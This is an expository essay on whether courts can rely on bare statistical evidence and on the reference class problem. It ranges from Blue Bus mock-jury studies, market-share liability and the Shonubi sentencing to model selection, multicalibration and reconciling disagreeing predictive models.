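In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether ordinary people share this reluctance. His participants read about Mrs. Prob, who is colour-blind and is suing the Blue Bus Company because a bus killed her dog. Only that company and the Grey Bus Company use the road. Some participants learned that Blue Bus accounts for 80% of the traffic. Others read that an attendant at a weighing station ten minutes away had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and that his log was wrong 20% of the time. Both groups put the probability that one of the Blue Bus Company's buses was responsible at about 80%. But only 8.2% of those with the traffic figure found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of those with the attendant's log.

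Wells then tested a subtler pair of versions. In one, an official compared tyre tracks from the dog with both companies' buses and found that the tracks matched 80% of the blue buses and 20% of the grey ones. In the other, the official used a technique that is right 80% of the time and said he believed a blue bus had hit the dog. The probabilities were again the same, but participants tended to find the company liable only in the second version. Wells concluded that jurors give weight to evidence if their view of the facts would change their view of the evidence. For example, a juror who decides that the bus was grey must also decide that the attendant made a mistake, but can still accept the traffic figure.

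Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, replicated the result but found evidence against this explanation. They also ruled out the idea that people simply trust other people more than numbers, since participants found a computer program's conclusion as persuasive as a human witness's. The best predictor was how easily participants could imagine that a grey bus had done it, but this explained only part of the difference.

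Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes (2012) report five further experiments in *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making*. One reproduced the original effect. In another, a witness's uninformative testimony changed people's verdicts but not their estimates of the probability.

A smaller replication by Tripp (2010), *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, found a weaker effect. Across versions with 80% and 40% figures, 44% of the students who read about the attendant found the company liable, against 24% of those who read about the tyre tracks. In the 80% versions, those who read about the tracks thought the company more likely to be responsible (77% against 69%) but found it liable less often. The study kept only 92 of its 152 participants. It excluded 38 because they could not identify the meaning of "preponderance of the evidence"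 (more than 50%) just after reading its definition.

Ross cites a 1996 study by Wright and colleagues in which mock jurors' reluctance largely disappeared when the probability was 99.9%. This poses a problem for theories on which bare statistics can never be enough, although mock jurors could be wrong at 99.9%, at 80% or at both.

### What might bare statistics lack?

Many philosophers think the reluctance is justified because bare statistics lack something other than a high probability. They disagree about what it is.

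Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that evidence is individualised when it is causally connected to the fact it is meant to prove. In her example a taxi causes an accident, and six in ten of the cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab. A witness who saw a red cab would supply individualised evidence, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red to him. Evidence that Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening would also count, because the party would explain why one of its cabs caused the accident. Red Cab's share of the cabs in town has no such connection to the accident. Statistics can pass Thomson's test, however. If a firm's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, the firm's intention to discriminate could explain both that gap and its refusal to hire a particular applicant.

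Thomson uses a lottery to explain why causes matter. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets. He is right to think it 95% likely that Bert will lose, but even if Bert does lose, Alfred did not *know* that he would and was just lucky to be right. Saying "I know" invites others to rely on your word, and the more they stand to lose if you are wrong, the firmer your grounds must be. Thomson thinks something similar is true of a jury's verdict.

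Thomson's drunken party example also creates a difficulty for her. The party counts as evidence because it makes a red cab more likely to cause an accident. But so does having more red cabs on the road, and it is not obvious why the party should count when the size of the fleet does not. The tyre tracks in Wells's experiment raise the opposite problem, because the bus that killed the dog made them, yet participants treated them much like a traffic statistic. Thomson could answer that the tracks are causally connected to a type of tyre, and that only a statistic connects that type of tyre to the company.

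Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, replace the causal link with a condition called sensitivity. Your belief is sensitive if you would probably not have held it had it been false. If you read in a newspaper that your lottery ticket lost, your belief is sensitive, because the paper would probably have printed your numbers if you had won. If you believe it only because of the odds, you would believe it even if you held the winning ticket. Similarly, a reliable witness would probably not have described a red bus as blue, but the Blue Bus Company's market share would be the same whichever company's bus hit the pedestrian.

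However, a verdict can be sensitive only because the numbers happen to fall right at the court's threshold. Suppose a court convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 99%. If Hank had held back and everyone else had acted the same, there would have been 98 attackers instead of 99, and the court would have acquitted him, so its verdict against him is sensitive. Yet the court would convict all 100 prisoners on the same evidence, including the innocent one, and Hank's conviction seems no fairer than before.

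The philosopher Martin Smith instead asks whether an error would need explaining. If a witness says the bus was blue and it was not, there must be an explanation, such as that she lied or the light was bad. If 90% of the buses are blue and this one was not, no such explanation is needed. As he writes on the Oxford University Press blog, "you took a gamble and you lost". On his account, evidence gives *normic support* to a claim if it would take an explanation of this kind for the claim to be false despite the evidence. Enoch and colleagues accept the contrast but find the idea of "calling for an explanation" too obscure to rely on. DNA is a harder problem for Smith, because a coincidental match needs no special explanation either. His test therefore seems to reject a match as sufficient on its own, even if only one person in a trillion has the profile.

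Others hold that a court needs knowledge, or at least a finding that could not easily have been wrong. This requirement explains the lottery cases well, but it would also rule out much ordinary civil proof. Enoch and colleagues observe that courts readily rely on a witness who is about 70% reliable, though nobody would say her testimony alone lets a court know which company's bus it was.

Their deeper objection is that courts should not care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask parents to choose a criminal justice system for their children to live under. System A convicts only when the court knows the accused is guilty, but it makes more mistakes. System B has less respectable grounds for its verdicts but convicts fewer innocent people. Choosing A, they argue, would be a kind of fetishism. They return to the point in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* and insist that their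 theory of knowledge was never meant to justify rules of evidence.

Enoch and colleagues instead justify those rules by incentives. If a court will convict everyone in the yard because 99 prisoners attacked, a prisoner gains nothing by holding back. A court that relies on evidence of what each person did gives him a reason to behave. This practical advantage of sensitive evidence depends on people being able to foresee what the evidence will be, and a prisoner deciding whether to join a riot does not know that exactly 99 men will attack. In the Blue Bus case, incentives may favour using the statistics, because a bus company that expects to escape liability whenever nobody can identify the bus has less reason to train its drivers.

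### Buchak's stolen phone

The philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes *credence*, a degree of confidence such as 91%, from outright belief, which means taking something to be true. In her example, you leave Jake and Barbara alone in a room and return to find your phone gone. Suppose men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones, and you know nothing else relevant about either of them. Your credence that Jake took it should then be 10/11, or about 91%. But Buchak thinks you should not believe that he did, and he could fairly protest that you have no evidence about him in particular.

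This matters because of how blame works. We blame people according to how bad their act was, not according to how sure we are that they did it. Someone who is 91% confident does not blame Jake for 91% of a theft. She must first settle whether he stole the phone, and Buchak argues that a statistic about men cannot settle that. (Other philosophers say that the moral cost of wrongly suspecting Jake raises the amount of evidence needed to believe it, and some extend Buchak's reasoning to decisions by algorithms.)

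Her argument suits criminal trials, where a conviction expresses blame, but it is less persuasive when a court is deciding who should pay for an injury. Unlike blame, money can be divided according to probability, and Ross notes that people dispute whether civil judgments involve moral blame at all. Even so, *Liability for Possible Wrongs* argues that the traditional civil burden of proof also requires a minimal belief about what actually happened, based on evidence specific to the occasion.

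### Figures about a crime and figures about a type of person

The yard figure describes the attack that Hank is charged with. Prosecutors may also have figures for how often a certain type of person commits a certain type of crime. In *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) treat the two kinds of figure separately, because being in the yard is not a lasting trait with a meaningful link to crime.

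In one example, people with earlier convictions commit 80% of the burglaries in an area but make up only 1% of its population. An earlier conviction is therefore about 80 times as common among burglars as among other people, so a simple use of Bayes' rule would multiply the odds that a suspect with an earlier conviction is guilty by about 80. In *United States v. Vue* (1994), two brothers of Hmong ancestry were accused of drug offences in Minneapolis. Police data linked 95% of the city's smuggling cases to Hmong people, who made up 6% of the population. The same reasoning would multiply the odds of the brothers' guilt by nearly 16, raising a 50% chance of guilt to 94%.

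Di Bello and colleagues reply that these ratios help to show only that a person has committed, or will commit, *some* burglary, whereas a trial is about one particular burglary. Burglars who pick locks in a wealthy neighbourhood by day, for example, may be far more or less likely than burglars in general to have earlier convictions. Nobody has the figure for burglaries like the one on trial, they say, so nobody can tell how strong the profile is as evidence. They suggest that judges use such profiles more freely when deciding whether to release someone before trial because that decision concerns any future offence.

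The weak point is the step from "we lack the exact figure" to "we cannot say what the evidence is worth". If nothing suggests that this burglary is unusual, a bettor may use the average for all burglaries, just as he used 0.16 for the woman whose room nobody recorded. Di Bello and colleagues reject averaging, and compare the profile to an eyewitness whose viewing conditions are unknown. But a figure such as "right 95% of the time" is itself an average over good and bad viewing conditions. If averaging is illegitimate for burglars, it is hard to see why the 95% witness's testimony should be enough to convict Hank. Their argument is much stronger when there is a specific reason to think the crime is unusual.

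### When refusing statistics leaves the injured with nothing

Ross argues that a rule against bare statistics protects defendants from mistaken verdicts but also guarantees that some injured people with valid claims will lose. He uses the term *epistemic gaps* for cases where someone has wrongly caused harm and the possible culprits are known, but the victim cannot show which of them was responsible.

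British asbestos cases are his main example. Workers in heavy industry often had many employers who negligently exposed them to asbestos dust, and some developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. A popular theory at the time held that a single fibre could cause it, so one employer might be entirely responsible, but no one could tell which. Under the usual test, a worker had to show that he would not have fallen ill *but for* a particular employer's negligence. Since he could not show this, every employer would escape liability.

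In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) and later cases, the courts made an exception for employers whose negligence had materially increased the risk. A worker could recover all his damages from any of them, and that employer could then claim contributions from the others in proportion to the risk each had created. Lord Bingham acknowledged that this might be unjust to an employer, but thought this "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim". Ross grants that lawyers disagree about how to interpret these judgments.

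An earlier California precedent is *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters fired towards a third, who was hit in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun the pellet came from. According to *Causation and Liability*, the court held both hunters liable. In Thomson's criminal variation, one hunter fires 95 of the 100 pellets and the other fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. She thinks it would be wrong to convict the first hunter of murder on the 95% figure, although he is plainly guilty of attempted murder.

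The American drug DES led to a different solution. Doctors prescribed it to prevent miscarriages, and about thirty years later it was found to cause cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. By then the daughters could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California courts developed *market-share liability*, under which each negligent manufacturer pays the same share of the damages as it had of the market. A company may well pay for injuries that its pills did not cause, but over many cases it should pay for about as much harm as it caused.

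The same rule could apply to the Blue Bus case. Suppose there are 100 such accidents, each worth £10,000 in damages. The Blue Bus Company, which runs 65% of the buses, causes 65 of them, and the Red Bus Company causes the other 35.

| Rule | Blue Bus pays | Red Bus pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every claim | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Likelier company pays in full | £1,000,000 | £0 | £1,000,000 |
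| Each pays its market share | £650,000 | £350,000 | £1,000,000 |
| What each company actually owes | £650,000 | £350,000 | £1,000,000 |

*Causality and Association* (2007) describes the British judge Lord Mackay's response to the example of a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one. He rejected relying on statistics alone, largely because the blue firm would have to pay for every accident when it was responsible for only 75% of them. Making each company pay in proportion to its market share would meet that objection.

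Splitting the bill works less well in a single accident. If Blue Bus pays the full £10,000, there is a 35% chance that it is innocent, so the average amount an innocent company pays is £3,500. If the companies split the bill, the innocent one pays £3,500 if Blue Bus was responsible and £6,500 if Red Bus was, which averages £4,550 when weighted by those odds. Splitting the bill means an innocent company never pays the full £10,000, but its main advantage appears only over many accidents. Ross is right that both approaches come closer to what the companies owe than dismissing the claim, which leaves the whole £10,000 unpaid.

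Market-share liability also depends on market shares roughly reflecting the harm each company does. Ross would let a company rebut the presumption by showing that it was safer than its competitors. If a manufacturer with 20% of the market has gone out of business, a rule that makes each firm pay only its own share leaves victims without 20% of their compensation. The asbestos rule avoids this, because a worker can recover full damages from an employer that still exists.

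The hardest objection to Ross is that all the DES manufacturers and asbestos employers had been negligent, while only one bus company was. Market-share liability for buses would therefore make a blameless company pay. Ross replies that the two companies probably impose similar risks on pedestrians, and that chance decides which of them has the accident. He also argues that bus companies could fit trackers to their vehicles, so it is partly their own fault if nobody knows whose bus it was. The tracker argument is better, since liability would give the companies a reason to fit trackers. The risk argument works only if their safety records are similar, and a careful company would deny that.

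Ross also imagines a Monopoly Bus Company that owns all but 1 in 10,000 of the buses passing through an area. It seems perverse to deny the injured pedestrian any compensation in this case, although every theory that rules out the Blue Bus evidence also rules out this evidence. The example is closer than the Blue Bus to *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, where the defendant had the only franchise on the street. Ross's argument is about civil claims, and he thinks criminal proof needs a separate justification. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction too. Dividing liability by market share wouldn't work in criminal cases, since nobody would think it just to make each of the hundred prisoners serve 99% of a sentence.

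### Why a DNA match is treated differently

According to Kotsoglou, the English Court of Appeal first held that a DNA match alone was not enough for a conviction, but later held that a jury can in principle consider a case that depends entirely on the defendant's DNA being on an object left at the scene. Several philosophers who reject relying on statistics alone also make an exception for DNA, arguing that its chance of error is so small.

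That explanation is the prosecutor's fallacy again, since a rare profile does not by itself make guilt equally certain. If 1 person in a billion has the profile and any of 60 million other people could equally well have left the DNA, the probability that the defendant is the source is about 94%, lower than Hank's 99%. In practice, many profiles are far rarer, and facts such as where a person lives reduce the number of plausible sources. But the size of the probability may not be why a jury accepts DNA and rejects the yard figure.

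The causal account explains the difference better. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) argues that camera footage is valuable because the events of the crime caused what the camera recorded. Likewise, the profile in a bloodstain comes from the person who bled. A match is also sensitive, since the defendant would almost certainly not have matched if someone else had left the blood, whereas the figure for the yard would barely change if Hank were innocent. A match also separates the defendant from nearly everyone else, while the evidence against Hank applies equally to the other 99 prisoners.

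A causal connection is still not enough by itself. A marker shared by 1 in 20 possible sources comes from the culprit's body just as surely as a full DNA profile does, but nobody would convict on it alone. A full profile is persuasive because it is also extremely rare. Even so, it proves only who left the DNA. In the English cases, the DNA was on a grenade's firing pin, a scarf and a balaclava, all of which someone could have handled before the crime.

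## A person belongs to many groups: which group's figures apply?

In the story of the prison yard, all anyone knows about Hank is that he is there, so there is only one base rate to apply. Real defendants, patients and customers belong to many groups at once, and the groups have different rates. In 1866 the logician John Venn asked how likely John Smith, a consumptive Englishman of 50, was to live to 61. Englishmen of 50 die at one rate and consumptives at another, and Smith is both. Venn noted that anyone has "an indefinite number of properties" and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The mathematician Franklin recounts in *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems* that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the reference class problem.

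Suppose an insurer covers 20,000 drivers and wants to know how likely one of them is to make a claim next year. She is 22 and lives in a district called Harbour. Last year's records give four answers.

| Reference class | Drivers | Claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 20,000 | 1,400 | 7% |
| Under 25 | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| Harbour | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |
| Under 25 and in Harbour | 200 | 4 | 2% |

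She belongs to all four classes, and each rate is correct for its class. The last rate is lower than the rates for her age and her district, perhaps because most young people in Harbour are students who seldom drive. An average of 15% and 5% can't be that low, so a mixed rate can't replace it.

The last row takes the most into account, but it depends on only four claims. Two more would have made the rate 3%, and two fewer 1%. Each further fact about the driver shrinks the class until it contains only her, and there is no data yet on what she will do next year.

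### Why other views of probability have the same problem

On the frequentist view, a probability is a rate in some class, so stating one requires choosing a class. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem affects every interpretation of probability that offers real guidance, though philosophers often treated it as a defect of frequentism alone.

On the classical interpretation, a probability is a proportion of equally possible cases, so it depends on how one divides up the cases. On the logical interpretation, it is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, so it changes with the evidence one includes. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, so someone must decide which features belong to the set-up. Subjectivists regard probabilities as personal degrees of confidence. If nothing constrains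 that confidence, the problem of choosing a group disappears, but an insurer has no reason to rely on the resulting probabilities. If a person should match her confidence to known rates, she has to decide which rates. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a patient's probability a degree of confidence leaves open which facts should determine it.

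Hájek proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. On this view, the driver has no unconditional chance of making a claim, only a chance given her age, a chance given her district, and so on. The rows of the table don't contradict each other, because each gives her chance under a different condition. He concedes that this does not settle which row the insurer should act on. Carnap's advice to use the total evidence helps only if there are figures for people who match all of it.

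### Eight trips and 117 other smugglers

On 10 December 1991, customs officers at JFK Airport in New York detained Charles Shonubi, who had flown in from Lagos. Over two days he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. A jury convicted him, and Judge Weinstein found that he had also made seven earlier smuggling trips. Federal guidelines tied the sentence to the total quantity of drugs, including drugs that prosecutors had never charged him with importing. Nobody knew how much he had carried on the earlier trips.

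Weinstein first assumed eight equal loads, totaling 3,419.2 grams. This raised the sentencing range from 78–97 months to 151–188 months, and he imposed 151. In 1993 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit threw out the sentence and demanded "specific evidence", such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

For the second sentencing, the court received the weights of heroin carried by 117 other Nigerians whom officers had caught at JFK with swallowed balloons during the same period. Their average load was 432.1 grams. David Boyum, the government's expert, had a computer draw seven of these loads at random and add them up, 100,000 times. He concluded that there was a 75% chance that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on the seven trips.

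David Schum, a court-appointed expert, filled 103 balloons with powdered sugar, considered the task of swallowing them, and concluded that smugglers learn to carry more with practice. He therefore assumed that Shonubi's first load was the smallest carried by any of the 117 smugglers and that his later loads increased in steps to 427.4 grams. This gave a total of 1,930 or 1,479 grams for all eight trips, depending on how fast Shonubi was assumed to learn. Boyum's average would give about 3,450 grams. The experts had used the same 117 smugglers, so agreeing on a reference class did not settle the total.

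Weinstein found that the total was between 1 and 3 kilograms. The appeal court had also required a longer sentence because Shonubi had lied at his trial, and with that increase Weinstein again sentenced him to 151 months.

Chief Judge Newman (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, rejected this sentence too, because the records showed what 117 other people had done. He was especially strict because the guidelines punished uncharged conduct as severely as a conviction would. Evidence about Shonubi himself was not automatically enough either. The first estimate came entirely from his own last trip, and the court had refused to extend it to the other seven trips.

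Weinstein had pointed out that the 427.4 grams was also an estimate, because a chemist had weighed the heroin in four of the 103 balloons and multiplied. Newman replied that Shonubi had not objected to that estimate, that it concerned the crime the jury had convicted him of, and that the balloons were his own. Michael Finkelstein, the defence's statistician, gave a better reason for distinguishing it from an estimate based on the 117 smugglers. The chemist chose the four balloons at random, but the smugglers were the ones who got caught. If larger loads make capture more likely, their average load is too high an estimate for undetected trips. The same problem applies to Shonubi's last trip, on which he was caught.

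The trial court then sentenced him on the 427.4 grams alone. Its final opinion, also called *United States v. Shonubi*, gives a sentencing range starting at 97 months, so the estimates had added four and a half years. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Pauling* (2019) still requires specific evidence of drug quantities, or evidence from which a jury can logically extrapolate them. According to Kotsoglou, Germany's Federal Labour Court has been similarly cautious, holding that a simulation like Boyum's is not conclusive for an individual case.

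Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson criticised the estimate in 2001 for a different reason. They saw no good justification for judging Shonubi by the class of Nigerian smugglers at JFK when he belonged to many others. He also collected tolls on the George Washington Bridge, and an estimate based on toll collectors would have been about zero. Colyvan and Regan later wrote that "there is no principled way to establish the relevance of a reference class".

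The toll collectors are easy to dismiss, since nobody thinks collecting tolls affects how much heroin a smuggler can swallow. Smugglers on their early trips, or couriers working for the same supplier, were more plausible alternatives. Their averages might well have differed, and the court had no figures for them.

### Narrow classes and overfitted ones

Reichenbach recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts this, provided that only relevant features are used to narrow the class. Standard statistical methods can measure how reliable the figures are. In one of his examples, 18 of 20 cars on a surveillance video ran a red light. The obvious estimate of the probability that the defendant's car did so is 90%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to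 97%. With 1,800 of 2,000 cars, it would run from about 89% to 91%.

Reichenbach's rule does not help when two classes overlap and nobody has figures for the overlap. Franklin uses an old example in which 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and Jones is a Texan philosopher. Neither class contains the other, so neither counts as the narrower one. Franklin regards this version of the problem as unsolved.

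Sometimes the figures for separate groups are enough to work out facts about their overlap. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (2025), the computer scientist Aaron Roth and the philosopher Alexander Tolbert quote a version of the gatecrasher case in which only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians, and Alfred is the only spectator who is both a Scout and a Canadian. Roth and Tolbert present this as a case with no clear answer, since the chance that Alfred didn't pay is 99% based on all spectators, 10% based on Scouts and 33% based on Canadians. But nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so someone who paid must be in both groups. Only Alfred is, so he paid. If 12 spectators had paid, the figures would not settle whether he did.

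The law professor Edward Cheng proposed a more general method. His example is a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill. American courts generally let such a claim go to a jury if she can show that the exposure at least doubled her risk. Suppose that her risk after the spill was 2 in 1,000. If her earlier risk was 0.8 in 1,000, it more than doubled, but if it was 1.5, it rose by only a third. She will argue for a low earlier risk by comparing herself with women under 50 who have no family history of cancer, and the defendant will argue for a higher one because she smokes.

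Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, compares choosing a reference class to fitting a curve through scattered points. A straight line may miss a real bend, just as too broad a class misses real differences. A very wiggly curve passes close to every point but predicts new ones badly because it has followed random noise. Statisticians call this overfitting, and too narrow a class has the same problem. Cheng would choose between classes with the formulas that statisticians use to choose between curves.

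One of these, which Franklin says Cheng recommends, is Akaike's information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates, L is the probability it gives to the observed data, and a lower score is better. For the 20,000 drivers, separate rates for each combination of age group and district score about 46 points lower than separate rates by age alone, and about 188 lower than rates by district alone. If the insurer also split each of the four groups by whether the car's number plate is odd or even, the four extra rates would add 8 to the score, and the improvement in fit due to chance would typically subtract only about 4. The criterion therefore favours the 2% figure for the young Harbour driver and would reject a class that depends on her number plate.

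Cheng concedes that nobody knows how to find the single best model, but he thinks courts only have to decide which side's class is better. This improves on leaving the choice to a jury's intuition, but it requires data that allow the two classes to be compared, and Shonubi's judges had none on couriers' early trips. The comparison also judges how well each way of grouping people works overall, and the better one may still suit a particular plaintiff badly. Lawyers can search through many classes and propose only those that help their client.

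Franklin thinks Cheng's approach is workable but sees nothing special about models with few estimated quantities. Some methods instead average nearby cases, giving more weight to the most similar ones. Statisticians decide how much to average by leaving out one case at a time and checking how well the others predict it. The aim is to predict new cases well, and a simpler model may or may not do that.

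### Relevant features and causes

Franklin argues that the ideal class contains everything that shares all the relevant features of the case. A feature is relevant to an outcome if the two vary together, as the number of bathrooms in a house does with its price. Both data and ordinary knowledge of causes can show which features are relevant, and opposing lawyers can challenge claims about causes in court. For Shonubi, Franklin would use Nigerian smugglers at JFK in the same period, because nationality, method, airport and period all plausibly affect the load. He finds it hard to believe that no principled method exists, since people and animals judge risks from frequencies every day, usually well enough to survive.

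Whether a group's figures are relevant depends on what else one knows about the person. Roth and Tolbert describe an evening at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a white woman handed the Black historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so race was correlated with being an attendant. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so once she had looked at his clothes, his race was no further evidence of whether he worked there.

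Knowing what causes an outcome helps to exclude accidental patterns. Cheng imagines a class of women who own blue handbags, like sushi and drive red sedans. If their cancer rate happened to be high, nobody would expect the next such woman to have a high risk. But a feature can predict an outcome without causing it, as a cough predicts pneumonia because pneumonia causes coughing.

Causal knowledge can also suggest how to fill in a missing figure, but this is risky. Suppose the insurer had no count of young drivers in Harbour. It knows that young drivers claim about 2.5 times as often as older ones, that Harbour drivers claim two thirds as often as drivers elsewhere, and that older drivers outside Harbour claim at a rate of 6.4%. If age and district affect claims independently, the rate for young Harbour drivers should be about 6.4% × 2.5 × 2/3, or nearly 11%. The recorded rate is 2%. Someone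 who knew about the students could have foreseen the error, but it can't be detected from the separate rates alone.

### Margins of error for one person

Psychologists have had a version of this dispute over tools that estimate how likely an offender is to be violent again. The tools add up points for facts such as age and criminal record, then give the share of past offenders with similar scores who reoffended. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke examined two widely used tools and argued that the margins of error were large for groups, and so large for individuals that the individual estimates were virtually meaningless.

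They used Wilson's confidence interval, a standard formula that gives a range for an underlying rate from a sample. If 30 of 100 past offenders with a certain score reoffended, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 40%. To get a margin for one person, they kept the observed rate but set the sample size to 1, which in this example widens the range to about 2% to 90%.

The biostatistician Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid replied in 2015 that this calculation is confused. A sample of one person can produce a rate of 0% or 100% but never 30%, so the formula's input could not occur. It is also unclear what the range from 2% to 90% is supposed to describe. The offender will either reoffend or not, so it cannot describe his actual behaviour. If it describes the rate among people with his score, the sample of 100 already shows that this rate is between about 22% and 40%. Imrey and Dawid add that the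 argument, if it worked, would apply to statistical risk prediction in general, including the kind doctors and insurers use. They conclude that it should play no role in debates about these tools.

They are right about the calculation, but a worry close to the one Hart and his colleagues raised is legitimate. The 100 people could consist of 50 with a 10% risk and 50 with a 50% risk, whom some further fact would tell apart. A score of 30% would then match the group's average but not the risk of anyone in it, as with the 0.16 for the unlabelled coins. No confidence interval calculated from "30 out of 100" can reveal this, however large the sample. The problem is the choice of reference class, and it calls for more information about the offenders instead of a wider margin.

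### Accuracy on many groups at once

Nobody can check a prediction of 30% against one person's behaviour, but a model that makes thousands of predictions can be wrong about a group in a way that shows up in the records. For any group S, one can compare the average prediction for its members with the share who actually had the outcome. The model is consistent with S, within a tolerance ε, if

|average prediction in S − actual rate in S| ≤ ε

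*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires this for every group on a long list at once. The groups may overlap, and they may depend on the model's own output, such as "everyone under 25 to whom the model gives 20%". A list of that kind extends calibration within groups, the requirement that the people given a score of x in each group have the outcome at rate x. (Hu's warning against reading a group's rate as a fact about each member applies here too.)

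A model that gives every Harbour driver 5% and everyone else 7.5% exactly matches the actual rate in both districts. But its average for drivers under 25 is 7.25%, and their actual rate is 15%. To correct this, the procedure raises every prediction in that group by 7.75 points. This changes the district averages, so the procedure checks them again and continues until no group on the list is off by more than ε.

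The procedure has to stop because each repair makes the model more accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a group makes up a share μ of the population and the model's predictions for it are off by g on average, shifting them by g lowers the score by μg². The score starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0. If every group on the list has a share of at least μ, and each repair corrects an average error of at least ε, the procedure makes at most 1/(με²) repairs.

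The amount of data needed grows with the precision demanded and with the rarity of the smallest group, but only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from a thousand groups to a million doubles that logarithm. The list must leave out groups that are too small to measure or that no feasible computation can pick out. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had proposed a stricter ideal, a class that nobody could divide further in a way that changes the rate. No finite amount of data can establish that a class meets this ideal.

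A model that is accurate for every group on the list can still be wrong about a group that is not on it. If the list contains all drivers, drivers under 25 and drivers in Harbour, a model that adds one adjustment for age and another for district can match the actual rates of all three exactly. But it predicts a rate of about 13% for young drivers in Harbour, whose actual rate is 2%.

### When two models disagree

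Two models can pass the same tests and still make very different predictions for many people. If a hospital sends nurses to the patients most likely to need readmission, the choice of model determines who gets a visit. Roth and Tolbert call this the reference class problem at scale and show how to use the models' disagreements to correct them.

The procedure first collects the patients for whom the two models' predictions differ by more than ε, then splits them by which model's prediction is higher. Suppose model 1's prediction is higher for 1,000 patients, with an average of 30% compared with 10% from model 2. The hospital looks at past patients of the same kind and finds that 12% came back. Model 1 is 18 points too high, so the procedure lowers its predictions for this group by 18 points. Model 2 is only 2 points off and can stay as it is. The procedure then repeats these steps for the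 remaining disagreements.

At least one model must be wrong about such a group, because two averages that differ by more than ε cannot both be within ε/2 of the actual rate. If the models disagree about at least a share ε of all patients, one of the two groups contains at least ε/2 of them. Correcting the worse model for that group lowers its Brier score by at least

(ε/2) × (ε/2)² = ε³/8

The procedure must end because neither score can fall below 0. When it ends, the two models' predictions differ by more than ε for less than a fraction ε of the patients, and neither model is less accurate overall than it was at the start.

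Roth and Tolbert work out an example in which both models start with a Brier score of at most 0.1 and should end up agreeing to within 5 points on 95% of people, with 95% confidence that the procedure succeeds. They estimate that this takes about 800 rounds, which run in seconds, and 34,000 records. These estimates leave out constant factors, and the argument above allows up to 12,800 rounds in the worst case. Using fresh data for each round would take nearly a million records by their formula, so the lower number depends on techniques for reusing data safely. The number of records needed does not grow with the amount of information recorded about each person or with the complexity of the models.

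Two models can agree and still be wrong about individuals. If both give every driver 7%, they agree perfectly and the procedure stops at once, although the rate for young drivers is 15%. Adding a long list of groups to the procedure helps, because both models must then also be right on average for each group. But within a group of patients with a correct average of 12%, some may have a much higher risk than others. The models may also still disagree about everyone in a small group. In a hospital with 10,000 patients, the tolerance allows predictions to differ by more than 5 points for 500 of them, who could include every patient with a particular rare disease.

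Roth and Tolbert accept that their method does not solve the problem for a single person. Some researchers hope that large neural networks avoid the problem, because they can learn from very many features without overfitting. Roth and Tolbert reply that equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same person. Their method also depends on records of what actually happened to people like those whose predictions are in dispute. It would have helped little in Shonubi's case, because nobody weighed what undetected smugglers carried.

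### When the group is also unknown

Now suppose the insurer knows that the driver lives in Harbour but has no record of her age. It has her first name, and 60% of its customers with that name are under 25. It can calculate a mixed rate for her from the base rates for the two age groups and the probability that she is under 25, but each of these figures has its own reference class problem.

Across the whole company, drivers under 25 claim at 15% and older drivers at 6.1%. With those base rates the mixed rate is

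0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 6.1% = 11.4%.

But she lives in Harbour, where the rates are 2% for young drivers and about 5.2% for older ones. Those rates give a mixed rate of only 3.3%. The insurer is equally uncertain about her age in both calculations.

The 60% also comes from a group, all the company's customers with her name, whatever their district. Drivers under 25 make up 10% of all customers but only 5% of those in Harbour. Her name raises the odds that a customer is under 25 from 1:9 to 3:2, a likelihood ratio of 13.5. If the ratio is the same in Harbour, the odds there rise from 1:19 to 13.5:19, a probability of about 42%, and the mixed rate becomes 3.8%. The ratio is wrong for Harbour if young people there tend to have different names from young people elsewhere, and the insurer cannot check this because it lacks the ages.

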